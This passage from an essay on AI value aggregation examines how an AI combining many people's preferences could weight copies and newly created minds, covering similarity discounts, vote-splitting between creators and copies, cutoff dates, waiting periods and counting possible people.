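*w*(*x*) = (1/*V*) ∫ d*z*/*n*(*z*),

where the integral covers all points *z* within *r* of *x*, *n*(*z*) is the number of constituents within *r* of *z*, and *V* is the total volume within *r* of anyone. Copies compete for the same voters, so an exact copy brings in no new votes.

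In a small example with *r* = 1, three minds are on a line, with Ada at 0, Ben at 10 and Carl at 11. Ada has a stretch of length 2 to herself. Ben and Carl each have a stretch of length 1 alone and split another of length 1 between them, so they get 1.5 each. The total is 5, which gives Ada 40% of the weight and Ben and Carl 30% each. Ben then makes exact copies of himself.

| Number of Bens | Ada | Carl | All Bens together |
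|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| Very many | 40% | about 20% | about 40% |

Ada loses no weight, as locality requires, but Carl loses up to a third of his because he resembles Ben. Locality protects people who are unlike the copier, and those who are somewhat like him are the most exposed to his copying.

A manipulator could also do this to Carl on purpose, by building minds that match him in every trait the distance measures but disagree with him about something it leaves out. If nobody else is near Carl, *n* exact lookalikes cut his weight to 1/(*n* + 1) of what it was, and symmetry and locality make this unavoidable. A careless choice of distance would therefore let people reduce their opponents' weight as well as increase their own.

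Ben can gain more by making copies that differ from him. If only he and Ada exist, each has half the weight. If he fills the range from 10 to 10.2 with copies, his group's share rises to 52.4%, whether there are two copies or a million. If he spreads three minds from 10 to 14, they get 75%, as three unrelated people would. But minds vary along many dimensions, and each extra dimension gives copies more room. In a space of 100 dimensions, copies within a tenth of *r* of Ben could in principle cover almost 14,000 times the volume he covers alone, though he would need at least that many copies.

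### A version for any kind of distance

The construction above needs a Euclidean space, in which each mind is a point with coordinates and distances follow ordinary geometry. Distances between minds may not follow it. Berriaud and colleagues instead use graphs, which work with any distance measure where a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

The AI picks a threshold and links every two constituents whose distance is no greater. Two constituents are in the same class if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same others. In the simplest version, all classes get equal weight and the members of a class divide it equally:

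*w*(*x*) = 1/(number of classes × size of *x*'s class).

The full rule repeats this for every threshold from 0 to α and averages the results, so who counts as a copy doesn't depend on a single cutoff.

Berriaud and colleagues prove a limit on how much weight an attacker can gain by adding copies. Suppose there are *N* constituents, the rule counts all thresholds equally, and every copy is within a distance ρ of the original. Then, however many copies are added, the original and its copies together get at most the weight that everyone within a distance α of the original had before, plus 2*N*²ρ/α.

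The limit is useful for a feed of thirty posts but not for all of humanity. With 8 billion constituents, 2*N*² is about 10²⁰, so the formula guarantees nothing unless the copies are almost perfectly identical. Actual results are probably much better than this worst case. In simulations with random feeds of thirty posts, the attacker's share leveled off at roughly a constant multiple of ρ/α.

A larger α catches more varied copies but also discounts more people who are merely similar. If α is small, attackers can make copies that differ by slightly more than α. Berriaud and colleagues think a designer can manage this tradeoff for online posts, because a message that differs enough from the original no longer reinforces the same claim. But a vote for settling Mars counts just as much when it comes from a mind that shares nothing else with its creator.

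### How one more mind can raise another's weight

When every constituent counts equally, adding a newcomer never increases anyone else's weight. Berriaud and colleagues prove that no clone-robust graph rule can guarantee this.

The proof uses six constituents. *a* is similar to *b*, and *b* is similar to *c*, but *a* and *c* are not similar. *d*, *e* and *f* are not similar to anyone. Before *c* joins, *a* and *b* form one of four classes, so the simple rule gives them 1/8 each. When *c* joins, *a* and *b* are no longer in the same class, because *c* is similar to *b* but not to *a*. There are now six classes of one, each with a weight of 1/6, so adding *c* has raised the weight of both *a* and *b* from 1/8 to 1/6.

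A different graph rule would not avoid the problem. Suppose that under some rule a newcomer never raised anyone's weight. Without *c*, symmetry and locality require *a* and *b* to get 1/8 each, so they can have at most 1/8 each once *c* is added. The same limit applies to *c*, which is in the same position as *a*. Without *b*, the other five have no links and get 1/5 each, so *d*, *e* and *f* can have at most 1/5 each once *b* is added. The six weights then add up to at most 3/8 + 3/5 = 39/40, but they must add up to 1, so no such rule exists.

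If a manipulator has two copies that the AI counts as one, he can build a third mind, *c*, as a decoy that resembles only one of them. His group's share then rises from 25% to 50%, which is what three constituents out of six would get with no discount.

Averaging over thresholds makes the trick less effective. If the similar pairs are at a distance of 1, all other pairs are at a distance of 2, and the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the decoy raises *a*'s weight only from 16.25% to 16.67%. The Euclidean construction avoids the problem because adding a newcomer never raises anyone else's weight. Its weakness is that copies have so much room to spread out.

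Berriaud and colleagues prove a second theorem, about copies that become different enough to lose their link. One might want both copies to gain weight in the same proportion, nobody else to gain, and those close to the pair to lose at least as large a fraction of their weight as those far away. No graph rule can always satisfy all these demands if copying is to affect only direct neighbors. This matters less to a manipulator than to an honest copy who asks why her weight has changed, since the change may be due to other people's resemblances and not to anything she did.

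These theorems hold for any collection of things with distances between them, including minds, but some of the reasons for wanting the axioms don't apply to minds. Berriaud and Wattenhofer designed their rule for combining tests of AI models, where a skill should not count twice because two tests measure it. They observe that equal treatment is of the utmost importance for voters but not required for tests. A person, unlike a test, might object to counting for half because she is redundant, and the axioms offer little support for her objection. Positivity guarantees her some weight, but that weight could be as small as a billionth, and symmetry guarantees her equal weight only with those whose position among the others is the same as hers.

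### Agreement and copying can look the same

An ideal discount would reduce the weight of copies but not of people who reached the same view independently. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that, for factual reports, this is impossible in general if the system has access only to the reports.

His example is three analysts who predict that a firm will default. In one case, they have separately studied its audited accounts, its bank payments and its suppliers. In the other, all three have read the same credit-rating report and put it in different words. If each source is right 80% of the time and default seemed 50% likely beforehand, three independent predictions make default 98.5% likely, while three versions of one prediction make it only 80% likely. The analysts' reports may be identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only those reports can be right in both.

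Bara calls a report *Z* an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the unknown fact Θ to someone who already has the reports *R*, that is, if *I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0. The definition doesn't depend on how a report is worded or who made it. A clone-robust rule can therefore wrongly discount independent reports that look alike, or wrongly give full weight to each of several reports that look different but come from one source.

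He tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a language model that read artificial documents. The system became badly overconfident when it treated up to 32 reports from a single source as independent. Its ranges contained the truth 94% of the time with one report and 26% of the time with 32. A program for removing duplicate reports did not solve the problem, because it responded mainly to how the reports presented the evidence. Changing the presentation altered the number of groups it found by about 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of true sources altered it by only 0.04, too little to distinguish from no effect.

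The result applies most directly if the AI consults its constituents to find the truth, for instance about which policy would make people happiest. Copies of one adviser would then add little information. In the same experiments, errors in repeated readings of a document had a correlation of about 0.72. By a standard formula, *m* readings whose errors have correlation ρ are worth *m*/(1 + ρ(*m* − 1)) independent ones, so 32 of these readings are worth about 1.4.

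The argument for discounting agreement that adds no new evidence applies less directly to preferences. A woman's wish to keep Mars untouched counts even if it isn't new evidence about anything, so her agreement with a million others is no reason to discount it. But an AI that discounts copies still has to tell whether the million are neighbors who came to agree or one man's copies. It can't tell from their preferences alone, so it would need records of where each mind came from.

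Even complete records would not determine how large the discount should be. Bara shows that reports from a common source can each add something, because different readers may notice different things. Similarly, two copies who have spent twenty years in different countries may between them have preferences that neither would have formed alone, even though both remember the same childhood.

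## Splitting a creator's weight among its copies and creations

An AI with records of where each mind came from can require anyone who creates a mind to give it part of their own weight. If a woman with one vote copies herself once, she and her copy have half a vote each, and nobody else's share changes. The AI doesn't need to measure how alike two minds are to apply this rule.

### Versions of the rule

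Shulman and Bostrom briefly mention the idea as one way to stop people from winning elections with duplicates. Bostrom and colleagues describe a broader version in a footnote. Some initial population would have votes, such as everyone who can vote today and their existing children once they grow up. After that, voting rights could only be inherited. A voter who creates a being that qualifies to vote, whether a copy, a surrogate or a biological child, would split their voting rights with it. Each clan, meaning a member of the initial population and all the copies and other beings descended from them, would therefore keep the same total voting power however fast it grew.

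A commenter in *Ideas wanted*, the 2013 discussion of democracy among emulations, proposed much the same for copies, whether "electronic or flesh". The commenter reasoned that if copies start out with the original's opinions, the political balance shifts only when someone changes their mind.

The blogger RogerDearnaley applies the rule only to emulations. In *3. Uploading*, each original biological person gets one vote. If the scan destroys the brain, the emulation takes over that person's vote. If the brain survives, the person and the emulation share one vote, and RogerDearnaley leaves open how they should divide it. Other kinds of AI have no vote in this system, according to RogerDearnaley and Herd in *After Alignment*.

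*3. Uploading* also makes the copies share one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth, which goes too far. Half a right not to be tortured is useless, and if a million copies shared one unit of moral worth, hurting one of them would hardly matter. Designers can split a creator's weight in the AI's goals without splitting rights or moral worth.

Another commenter in *Ideas wanted* suggested a harsher rule for illegal copying, under which all of the maker's legal rights, including property and titles, pass to the copy. The aim was to deter people without enslaving the copies. Others objected that an emulation about to copy itself has no reason to care which of the two ends up with the rights. They also asked about someone who makes 100 clones before the police arrive, since a hundredth of the maker's property might be too little for each clone to live on.

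The harsher rule limits influence no more than simple sharing does, because the maker and the copies have one vote between them either way. It would frighten an egoist who expects to stay the original, but a zealot who cares only about his cause loses nothing when a loyal copy votes in his place.

### Why copying stops paying

Suppose *n* constituents have one vote each and one of them makes *k* copies of herself. If she and her copies split her vote equally, each has 1/(*k* + 1) of a vote. Their combined share of the total remains 1/*n*, however many copies she makes.

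If a creator's weight is split among its copies, making them costs money but adds no weight, so nobody has a reason to make them for influence. Dr. Evil and his trillion copies would together have about one part in 8 billion of the total weight. The two factions that each spent a quarter of the prize on supporters would spend nothing on them. Adding copies also doesn't change the outcome of a Nash bargain, just as it didn't when all the A's shared one unit of weight.

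The rule also works on surrogates. A faction can defeat a discount for similarity by making its surrogates unlike each other, but this doesn't help if the AI considers only who made them.

New minds don't always agree with their creators. As before, let *p* be the chance that a new mind takes its creator's side rather than the opposite one. If a creator splits her vote equally with the new mind, her side gets half a vote from her and an average net vote of (2*p* − 1)/2 from the new mind, for a total of *p*.

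| Chance that the new mind agrees | Average net votes for the creator's side, if the newcomer gets a full vote | The same, if they split one vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 2 | 1 |

Creating a mind therefore never adds to the creator's influence, but the creator loses less influence the more loyal the new mind is. A single mother whose child is as likely to disagree with her as to agree loses half her influence, while a zealot who builds a perfectly loyal surrogate loses none. So the rule penalizes parents most, although they were not the problem it was meant to solve, and it gives people who want to create minds for other reasons a motive to make them obedient.

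How a lineage divides its weight also matters. Suppose Nora makes one copy, and that copy makes 98 more. If all 100 share the lineage's weight equally, Nora's share falls from 1/2 to 1/100, and her first copy's branch has the other 99/100. Members who disagreed could then gain influence within the lineage by copying themselves again. To prevent this, each creator must split only its own weight. Nora then keeps her half, and the other 99 share the rest.

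Under this version, a copy's weight depends on the order in which people make copies. If an original and all her copies double ten times, there are 1,024 minds with 1/1,024 of a vote each. If she instead makes ten copies one at a time, giving each half of her remaining vote, the first copy has half a vote, while she and the last copy have 1/1,024 each. If she makes all ten at once, all eleven minds have 1/11 of a vote each.

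No version of weight-splitting limits the influence copies can have in other ways. A thousand copies of a good speaker can still campaign, earn money and donate it. This matters a great deal in an ordinary election. It matters less if an AI works out what people would want on reflection, though the copies could still change people's values beforehand.

### Unequal votes by birth

If two parents with one vote each had to split their votes equally with their three children, each of the five would have 0.4 votes, while the childless couple next door would keep one each. The children would have less say than their neighbors because of a choice their parents made before they were born.

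If the children inherit their parents' weight, they will eventually have two-thirds of a vote each. Suppose every couple in one community has three children, every couple in another has two, and people marry within their own community. After ten generations, each member of the first community has (2/3)¹⁰ of a vote, or about one fifty-eighth, while each member of the second still has a full vote.

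Democracies deliberately treat votes differently from property. A citizen gets one vote even if her parents left her nothing, partly so that she can help change the rules about who owns what. This weakens one possible defense of splitting a creator's weight, which is that siblings already divide their parents' estate and few people think this wrongs them.

The rule also freezes each group's share of the total weight. In the earlier example, a group grows from 10% of the population to half of it in about 80 years. Under this rule it would still have 10% of the weight, so each member would count for a ninth as much as anyone outside the group. Britain had a similar problem before 1832, when nearly empty boroughs still elected members of Parliament and some large industrial towns had none. Bostrom and colleagues see the freeze as an advantage because it stops fast-growing clans from effectively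 disenfranchising slow-growing ones. That is a good reason when a clan can double in an hour, but a much weaker one when doubling takes a generation and the newcomers grow up among the people they will outnumber.

Splitting votes may do the most harm to digital workers. Suppose employers strongly prefer 1,000 unusually productive emulations, and each makes a million copies of itself to meet demand. The resulting billion workers would share 1,000 votes, while biological humans would have about 8 billion. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Splitting votes would give that underclass almost no say over the laws that allow the exploitation, while the employers who profit from it would keep their votes.

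### Copies who change their minds

Copies can vote differently from one another. If 600 of Nora's 1,000 equal descendants come to disagree with the other 400, her lineage casts 0.6 of a vote one way and 0.4 the other. Their disagreement has very little effect, because they share one vote. The split lasts for life, so two copies who have lived in different countries for twenty years still have half a vote each, while two strangers who happen to agree about everything have one each.

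The designers could let a copy's weight rise as it diverges from the original. Someone in *Ideas wanted* objected that any required percentage of divergence would be too easy to hack. A creator could make each copy differ by exactly the required amount in ways that didn't affect its vote.

*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) describes a being that can divide and merge at will. It splits into a thousand copies, and 200 of them go on to lead separate lives. If each copy gets a full share of votes and resources, the being can divide tactically to elect whomever it likes. If the copies split one share, those who want to stay independent will be poor and underrepresented, or will have to merge back with the others. Schwitzgebel thinks merging might resemble a death sentence, since it would end their separate lives.

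Guaranteeing each copy a decent life would remove the threat of poverty but not the political pressure. If the other 800 merge, they become one person with 0.8 of a vote, 800 times as much as any of the 200 who stayed separate.

### Finding the creator

The person who makes a copy may not be the person copied. Suppose a thief steals a scan of a politician's brain and runs 99 copies with altered opinions. If the politician has to share her vote with them, the thief has turned 99% of it against her. Clearly the thief should have to share his own vote instead. He then gains nothing, but the 99 copies, who are his kidnapping victims, get only a hundredth of a vote each.

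Splitting a creator's vote is harder when the creator is a company. Bostrom and Shulman count both an AI's original developer and whoever starts a particular instance as its creators. OpenMind, the imaginary company that sells the AI Emma, has no vote to share. If its employees, say 5,000 of them, shared their votes with ten million Emmas, each employee and each Emma would have about 1/2,000 of a vote. If the customers shared their votes instead, a customer who started ten instances would keep one-eleventh of hers. The designers could give all the Emmas a single vote to share, but then a faction would build many slightly different models and claim a vote for each.

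Emma may also have learned from the writing of a billion people. Even an emulation can have many contributors, since *3. Uploading* considers one that begins as a model of humans in general and only later learns to imitate a particular person. Taking weight from people for a mind they never agreed to create would be unfair, and it would also defeat the purpose of splitting. Suppose all *n* constituents contribute equally to a newcomer, so that everyone ends up with a share of 1/(*n* + 1). They would have the same share if the newcomer simply got a full vote. Splitting weight discourages people from creating supporters only if the weight comes from those who decide to create them.

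An AI with no weight has none to split, so a person it builds gets none, and neither do her descendants. Under American slavery, children similarly inherited their mother's legal status. But if the designers give such a person full weight, a faction can hire an AI with no weight to build supporters. The designers could deduct the new supporters' weight from whoever paid for the work, provided they can trace the money.

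Counting original biological people, as *3. Uploading* does, avoids some of these problems but doesn't cover a realistic emulation of a person who never lived. Such an emulation would have a human mind but no biological original whose vote it could inherit.

### Death and merging

If a person's weight lapses when they die, large families regain an advantage. If a couple split two votes equally with their three children, the children hold 1.2 votes in total after the parents die. Ten children would hold about 1.7. Humans would also lose weight with every generation, unlike digital minds that never died.

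To keep a lineage's total weight constant, the survivors must inherit the weight of any member who dies. Each member then gains weight when a relative dies, which is a dangerous incentive for copies who have fallen out. It is also unclear what should happen when the last member of a lineage dies. If her weight lapses, everyone else's share rises slightly, but if she can leave it to anyone she chooses, people will try to buy it.

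Merging is easier because the weights add up again. However often a being splits and merges, its total number of votes stays the same. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that artificial persons could also restore themselves from a saved copy. A restored copy could inherit the vote if the earlier version is gone, and share it otherwise. If two strangers merged into one person, that person would have two votes. This breaks the rule of one person, one vote, but it takes nothing from anyone else.

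### Would humans accept the same rule?

Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging rules like this by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. They imagine people who can produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably restrict how fast anyone could do this, because otherwise a few people would soon bankrupt the welfare system by having enormous numbers of children they couldn't support. Similarly, if humans could duplicate themselves, societies might require the creator to share a vote with the duplicates. If that requirement would be acceptable for humans, it may also be acceptable for digital minds.

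The splitting rule applies to everyone who copies themselves, whatever they are made of, so it fits the principle of substrate non-discrimination. That is a good reply to the charge of mere prejudice against machines, but the rule could still be unfair to copies. The people who adopted it would be originals protecting their own votes, and majorities have often accepted rules that were unfair to people who had no say.

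An exact copy has less reason to complain than other new minds. She remembers deciding to copy herself and, if she knew the rule at the time, accepting that her weight would be split. Schwitzgebel argues that we would owe more to humanlike AIs we created than to human strangers, as parents do to their children, so it also seems right for the creator to give something up. Neither point does much to justify the reduced vote of a designed surrogate or a child, who never agreed to it.

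The test also counts against splitting votes with biological children. Humans can already have children, and when those children grow up, democracies give them full votes without taking any from their parents. An exemption for children would therefore be reasonable, but it couldn't be only for humans. A digital parent who raised one new mind for eighteen years, with no more control over its opinions than a human parent has, would deserve the same exemption. Someone would have to check that the parent hadn't made many candidates and kept the most loyal one.

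## Counting only those who existed by a set date

To split a creator's weight, an AI has to know who made each mind, which may be a company, a thief, or a billion authors who contributed unknowingly. A rule based on dates avoids this problem because it depends only on when a mind began to exist. If minds made after a certain date never count, nobody can gain weight by making them, whether they are copies or designed constituents.

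### A list, a cutoff and a waiting period

Under a closed roster, the designers list every constituent and fix each one's weight before anyone starts making new minds. If the list has 8 billion names and equal weights, each person has one eight-billionth of the total for as long as the AI runs.

A cutoff franchise counts any being that came into existence before a set date and is still alive when the AI combines preferences, rather than only those on a list. CEV's restriction to existing humans works this way, except that its cutoff is the moment the AI starts, so Dr. Evil could make his copies a week beforehand.

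With a waiting period, new beings gain a vote only after they have existed for a fixed time, as citizens do at eighteen.

| Rule | Can a mind made after the date ever count? | Does a constituent's death raise everyone else's share? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed roster | No | No |
| Cutoff franchise | No | Yes |
| Waiting period | Yes, after the wait | Yes |

If the AI combines preferences only once, a waiting period has the same effect as a cutoff date. An AI that sets its goals in 2060 and requires eighteen years of existence will count only minds that already existed in 2042. The two rules differ if the AI keeps consulting its constituents, because more minds then complete the waiting period every year.

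### Announced dates and secret dates

If designers announce a future cutoff date, people have until then to create digital minds that support their preferences. If the number of copies doubled every hour, copies of a single mind could outnumber humanity within two days.

Keeping the date secret would prevent a rush to create digital minds before it. In the comments on Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, one reader suggested running CEV in secret and telling the public afterwards, but admitted that, as a member of the public, they would distrust any organization that did this and assume its story about a "Dr. Evil" was a cover for something sinister.

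That suspicion would be reasonable. Designers who know the date can add supporters of their own just before it, or compare several dates and keep the one whose result they like best. They could publish the date in encrypted form beforehand and release the key later, which would prove that they hadn't changed it but not that they hadn't taken advantage of it.

A public cutoff date that has already passed is better than a future date or a secret one, because nobody has a reason to rush to create minds and the designers have nothing to hide. A creator could still forge a claim by giving a digital mind false memories and a false creation date. A new emulation of a forty-year-old, for example, would sincerely remember being alive decades before the cutoff. To guard against this, the designers would need a list of people made at the time of the cutoff, and they would have to match each later claimant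 to a name on it. If a thousand emulations matched the same name, they would have to share its weight, so the designers would still need a rule for dividing it.

### Outlasting a waiting period

In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) proposes a probation system for AI agents that jointly decide what to include in a shared knowledge base. Every newcomer starts with a fixed minimum weight and gains more only after taking part in enough interactions and earning a good enough reputation. Johnson argues that creating *m* new identities therefore adds at most about *m* times the minimum weight, unless those identities do work that independent reviewers accept or win the trust of agents the system already trusts.

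This limits the weight each new identity adds, but a large enough number of them can still hold most of the total. If a newcomer had a hundredth of an incumbent's weight, Dr. Evil's trillion copies would together weigh as much as 10 billion incumbents. That would be 56% of the total, counting the 8 billion other people. Johnson acknowledges the same problem for agents, since they cost almost nothing to create, and calls the time they spend as newcomers "a weak barrier for patient adversaries". Johnson recommends also limiting how fast anyone can create identities, charging their operators for registration, and checking for suspicious behavior.

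Johnson also simulated the main parts of the system. With a moderate number of bad agents, about 83% of the contributions the system accepted were good, compared with 79% under a simple majority vote. But each run had a fixed population of 100 agents, so the simulation did not test how the system would handle a large influx of newcomers.

Newcomers to an AI's list of constituents could instead have no weight at all until their wait is over. How much this deters anyone depends on how the designers measure time. Take the earlier prices of $1,000 for a year of computing at human speed and $1 for a year of memory, and a waiting period of eighteen years:

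- If only clock time counts, a creator can leave the copies in storage for $18 each. Matching the votes of 8 billion people costs $144 billion.
- If only lived time counts, a copy running a thousand times faster than a human brain finishes its wait in less than a week. It costs about $18,000.
- If both count, a copy also costs about $18,000, but nobody can hurry it. Matching 8 billion people costs about $144 trillion.

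Requiring both is clearly the best of these options. But running the copies would get cheaper as computers improved, and copies who earned enough to cover their own expenses during the wait might cost nothing.

Johnson's idea of making newcomers earn their weight is harder to apply when an AI combines preferences. Agents in Johnson's system gain reputation when their votes match the final decision, which makes some sense if the question has a correct answer. With preferences, the same rule would reward newcomers for agreeing with incumbents. Honest dissenters would stay on probation, while a designed constituent could agree with the incumbents until it had full weight and then vote for its creator's cause. Johnson's simulation includes agents that build trust to exploit it later, but they make up no more than a tenth of the population.

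A long wait does give incumbents a warning. If they see that 10 billion loyal surrogates will become eligible to vote in 2078, they can extend the wait in 2077. But they could do the same to any newcomers whose votes they feared, including those who weren't created for political reasons.

### Killing rivals instead of copying supporters

Dr. Evil could also raise his share by killing everyone who disagrees with him. A cutoff franchise makes this more tempting because copying no longer works, which leaves killing as the most direct way to change the shares. Before the cutoff, a movement with 800 million supporters among 8 billion eligible people could reach half the weight by adding 6.4 billion copies. Afterwards, it could get the same result by killing 6.4 billion opponents. That number is absurdly large, but it falls as eligible people die of other causes. If the cutoff is 2005 and the AI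 combines preferences in 2100, the only constituents will be people over ninety-five. A movement could then gain weight without killing anyone, by keeping its own elderly members alive.

The designers could take away a killer's weight. Gunnar_Zarncke, another commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, compares CEV to a will that leaves money to all of a rich man's living relatives. An heir who murders another heir after the rich man's death usually loses his share, but one who does it beforehand may profit unless the will rules this out. Taking away the killer's weight would deter an egoist, but not a zealot who kills a thousand opponents, since his side would lose one vote and the other side a thousand.

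A closed roster removes the motive to murder the people on it if their weights survive death. The AI would infer from the available evidence what each dead person would have wanted, and give those wishes the same weight as before. Arbital leaves out people who are already dead, partly because they can't complain, and gives the physicist Leo Szilard as an example. But the main reason to count murder victims is that doing so removes a reason to murder people who are still alive.

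The evidence of what victims wanted may be poor, however. If a killer also destroys their letters and records, the AI will have to guess their preferences from people who resembled them, and after the massacre of a small ethnic group there may be few such people left. Brain scans made in advance would be much better evidence, but anyone who stole them could use them to make copies of the people scanned. Letting relatives inherit the weight doesn't require scans, but it gives them a reason to kill each other.

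Counting the dead also means the living gradually lose control. A century after the list closed, almost everyone on it would be dead, and the AI would be running the world mostly according to the wishes of people who had not lived to see what it was like by then.

### How far back to go

If the designers choose a past date, someone can ask for an earlier one. A commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* considers defining CEV by the population of about the year 2000. This would reward the groups that grew fastest between 1900 and 2000, so 1900 might be fairer, but the same reasoning could then favor 1800. The commenter also asks why Dr. Evil's gains would be illegitimate if those earlier gains were legitimate.

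The choice of date can change a group's weight a lot. Europe had about a quarter of the world's population in 1900 and about an eighth in 2000, while Africa's share rose from about 8% to about 13%. A baseline of 1900 would therefore give Europe about twice as much weight as a baseline of 2000. A baseline of 1491 would greatly increase the weight of the indigenous peoples of the Americas, whose numbers collapsed after Europeans arrived. With any of these dates, the designers would also have to decide which living people represent the dead, when most people descend from many groups.

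Gunnar_Zarncke answers that Dr. Evil changed the population on purpose, and that deliberate changes shouldn't count. The commenter Jiro replies that Rome destroyed Carthage on purpose, yet nobody proposes adding a couple of million Carthaginians to the calculation. Jiro asks why CEV can accept a population reduced by mass murder but not one increased by mass uploading. Gunnar_Zarncke then narrows the claim, arguing that the Romans weren't trying to influence CEV and that societies eventually stop holding people responsible for what their ancestors did.

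The narrower claim suggests a better way to choose the date. Alexandros, also in the comments, proposes using the date when someone first introduced CEV, since nobody could have tried to manipulate it before then. Yudkowsky's paper on CEV appeared in 2004.

This stops the regress if the date is meant to remove an incentive. Nobody in 1950 had children to influence an AI's goals, and nobody can go back and do it now. Any date before the incentive existed, whether 1900 or 2004, works equally well, so the designers can choose the latest one, which leaves out the fewest living people.

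Even a 2004 cutoff is probably too early, because knowing about the trick isn't enough to use it, and nobody can copy a human mind yet. A commenter called Blueberry suggests counting only people born before about 2005. That would exclude roughly a third of the people alive today, whose parents are unlikely to have had them to gain influence over an AI. The ideal cutoff is the day before someone first makes a mind for that purpose. But if that person works in secret, as Dr. Evil did, the designers may not learn the date until years later.

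None of this shows that the population on the chosen date was fair, and the people of Carthage still get no weight. A defender could say that weight belongs to people, not groups, so a Nigerian born in 1990 has a share because she exists, however fast Africa's population grew. But each of Dr. Evil's copies could say the same about himself. The relevant difference is that counting his copies would encourage people to make more of them, whereas counting her can't change how many people were born in 1990.

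### People who arrive too late

About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, a little over sixty years after the cutoff, the number of people born too late to be counted will equal today's population. If the AI lasts for centuries, nearly everyone who lives under it will have had no say in its goals.

A cutoff date would exclude a girl born an hour after it but include her two-year-old brother, even though Arbital's reasons for including very young children apply equally to both. She too will live in the future that the AI shapes, and her relatives might take offense if it left her out.

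The cutoff at least treats humans and digital minds alike. But if two beings differ only in when they came into existence, giving just one of them a vote is hard to reconcile with the principle that origin doesn't affect moral status. Exempting human children would avoid excluding the 130 million people born each year, but, as with vote-splitting, the exemption couldn't fairly leave out equivalent digital children.

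*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* explains why this exclusion could wrong a digital mind. Emma, the imaginary emulation that OpenMind sells, thinks much as an ordinary adult does, so she has a similar interest in taking part in the systems that shape her life. She has to live with their laws and economic rules, but she can't vote, own property or choose to enter a binding contract. Others promote her welfare only when they have an economic reason to. The paper calls this wrongful disenfranchisement, and its argument applies no matter when OpenMind created her. The argument is even stronger when an AI's goals are at stake, because people born after their country adopted a constitution can vote to amend it, but Emma might never be able to change what the AI does.

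Later beings might live so well under the AI that they would have little to complain about. The paper considers a similar defense of OpenMind, that Emma's life is good overall and that the alternative was not to create her. It replies with Schwitzgebel's example that you can't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that you once supported her pay raise. This reply seems right about the wrong done to Emma, although a good life would matter far more to her than one vote among 8 billion. The exclusion is more serious for a large group with shared interests, such as a billion digital workers who want shorter hours.

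A creator could also build minds that don't want a vote. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument designed to want, above all, to dive into the Sun and send back what it learns. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* gives reasons to doubt that designing a mind to welcome its treatment makes the treatment acceptable, including that its makers may give it no chance to reflect on its values and change them. A cutoff date would give creators a motive to build workers that don't want a vote, since they wouldn't campaign for one.

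### Speaking through incumbents

Beings created after the cutoff date may not need any weight of their own if those who already existed care about them. Parents want their children to do well, and an AI that follows the parents' wishes will account for this. Arbital makes the same point about animals, arguing that even a small minority that strongly wants to protect them should succeed, because most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with such a powerful AI.

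However, only the people who care about later minds give up influence to protect them. A woman who uses a tenth of her influence this way has less left for her other goals, while a neighbor who doesn't care about later minds keeps all of his. Arbital describes this as fair, because the programmers have no particular reason to side with her against people who disagree.

The cutoff is less fair to the beings who need protection, and Arbital describes a case in which it fails completely. Suppose that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would like a world in which they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. If they would enjoy this enough, their wishes outweigh even a strong objection from the other 10%. People who existed by the cutoff can therefore protect later beings whom most people merely neglect, but perhaps not those whom most people want to exploit. Digital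 workers could easily be among the exploited. In the 1760s, defenders of British taxes told American colonists that Parliament represented them "virtually", though they elected none of its members. The colonists replied that members of Parliament had every reason to tax them, because taxing the colonies spared voters in Britain.

Those who existed by the set date could also admit later beings as full constituents. Blueberry wants the birth cutoff to apply only to a first round of CEV, whose members could then let others in. Anyone left out of the first round by mistake can join later, but if that round includes ten trillion people whom someone created to win the vote, nobody can remove them, because they will outvote everyone else.

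This is a good argument for starting with a short list, but Blueberry's is very short. It leaves out emulations, people with mental illnesses, and anyone conceived with technical help such as in vitro fertilization. NancyLebovitz objects that making such a distinction in something so important would lead to prejudice. She also thinks children may know things about children's needs that most adults have forgotten. Blueberry replies that extrapolated adults would remember more.

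Even so, members of the first round would have a reason to keep others out. If 8 billion members admit 8 billion others as equals, each original member's share falls by half. And if people expect the first round to admit everyone who exists by the second, they have a reason to create supporters between the two rounds, so the second round would need its own cutoff date.

### Counting possible people

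A cutoff date makes the result depend on who happens to exist at the time. A commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* asks why CEV shouldn't use all the humans who could exist. Dr. Evil's trick is to fill one small region of the space of possible human minds with copies of himself. If every possible mind counted once, his copies would add nothing, because the AI would already have counted them as possibilities. Killing people wouldn't help him either, and nobody would be left out for being born too late.

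Wei Dai replies that this requires a definition of "human" that covers every possible human mind and no others, and he doesn't see how to write one. The designers could describe a typical mind and include everything within a certain distance of it. But then the result depends entirely on which mind they call typical, so they might as well use their own wishes. If they take the average of all existing humans, Dr. Evil can shift the average with his trillion copies.

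Another suggestion in the comments is to find the most extreme existing humans and count every possible mind between them. Near-copies of Dr. Evil then add almost nothing, but a single mind designed to have extreme preferences could have an enormous effect. Suppose existing people want to allow anywhere from zero to a million new minds a year, and the AI gives equal weight to every opinion in that range. The average is half a million. If someone creates one mind that wants to allow three million, the range grows and the average rises to a million and a half. Someone could also shrink the range by killing people with extreme opinions.

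MugaSofer raises a different problem in the same thread. For every possible mind that wants something, there may be another that wants exactly the opposite. If both count equally, they cancel out and give the AI no guidance. The designers could exclude some of these minds as not human because of what they want, but then the definition of "human" would decide the outcome.

### Letting a small group set the weights

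JGWeissman, another commenter on the story, suggests running CEV in two stages. The AI would first extrapolate the wishes of a small, hand-picked group of moral philosophers, but only on how to weight everyone fairly. It would then combine the preferences of all humanity using the rules they would have chosen. Under those rules, it would probably count a trillion Dr. Evils as one person.

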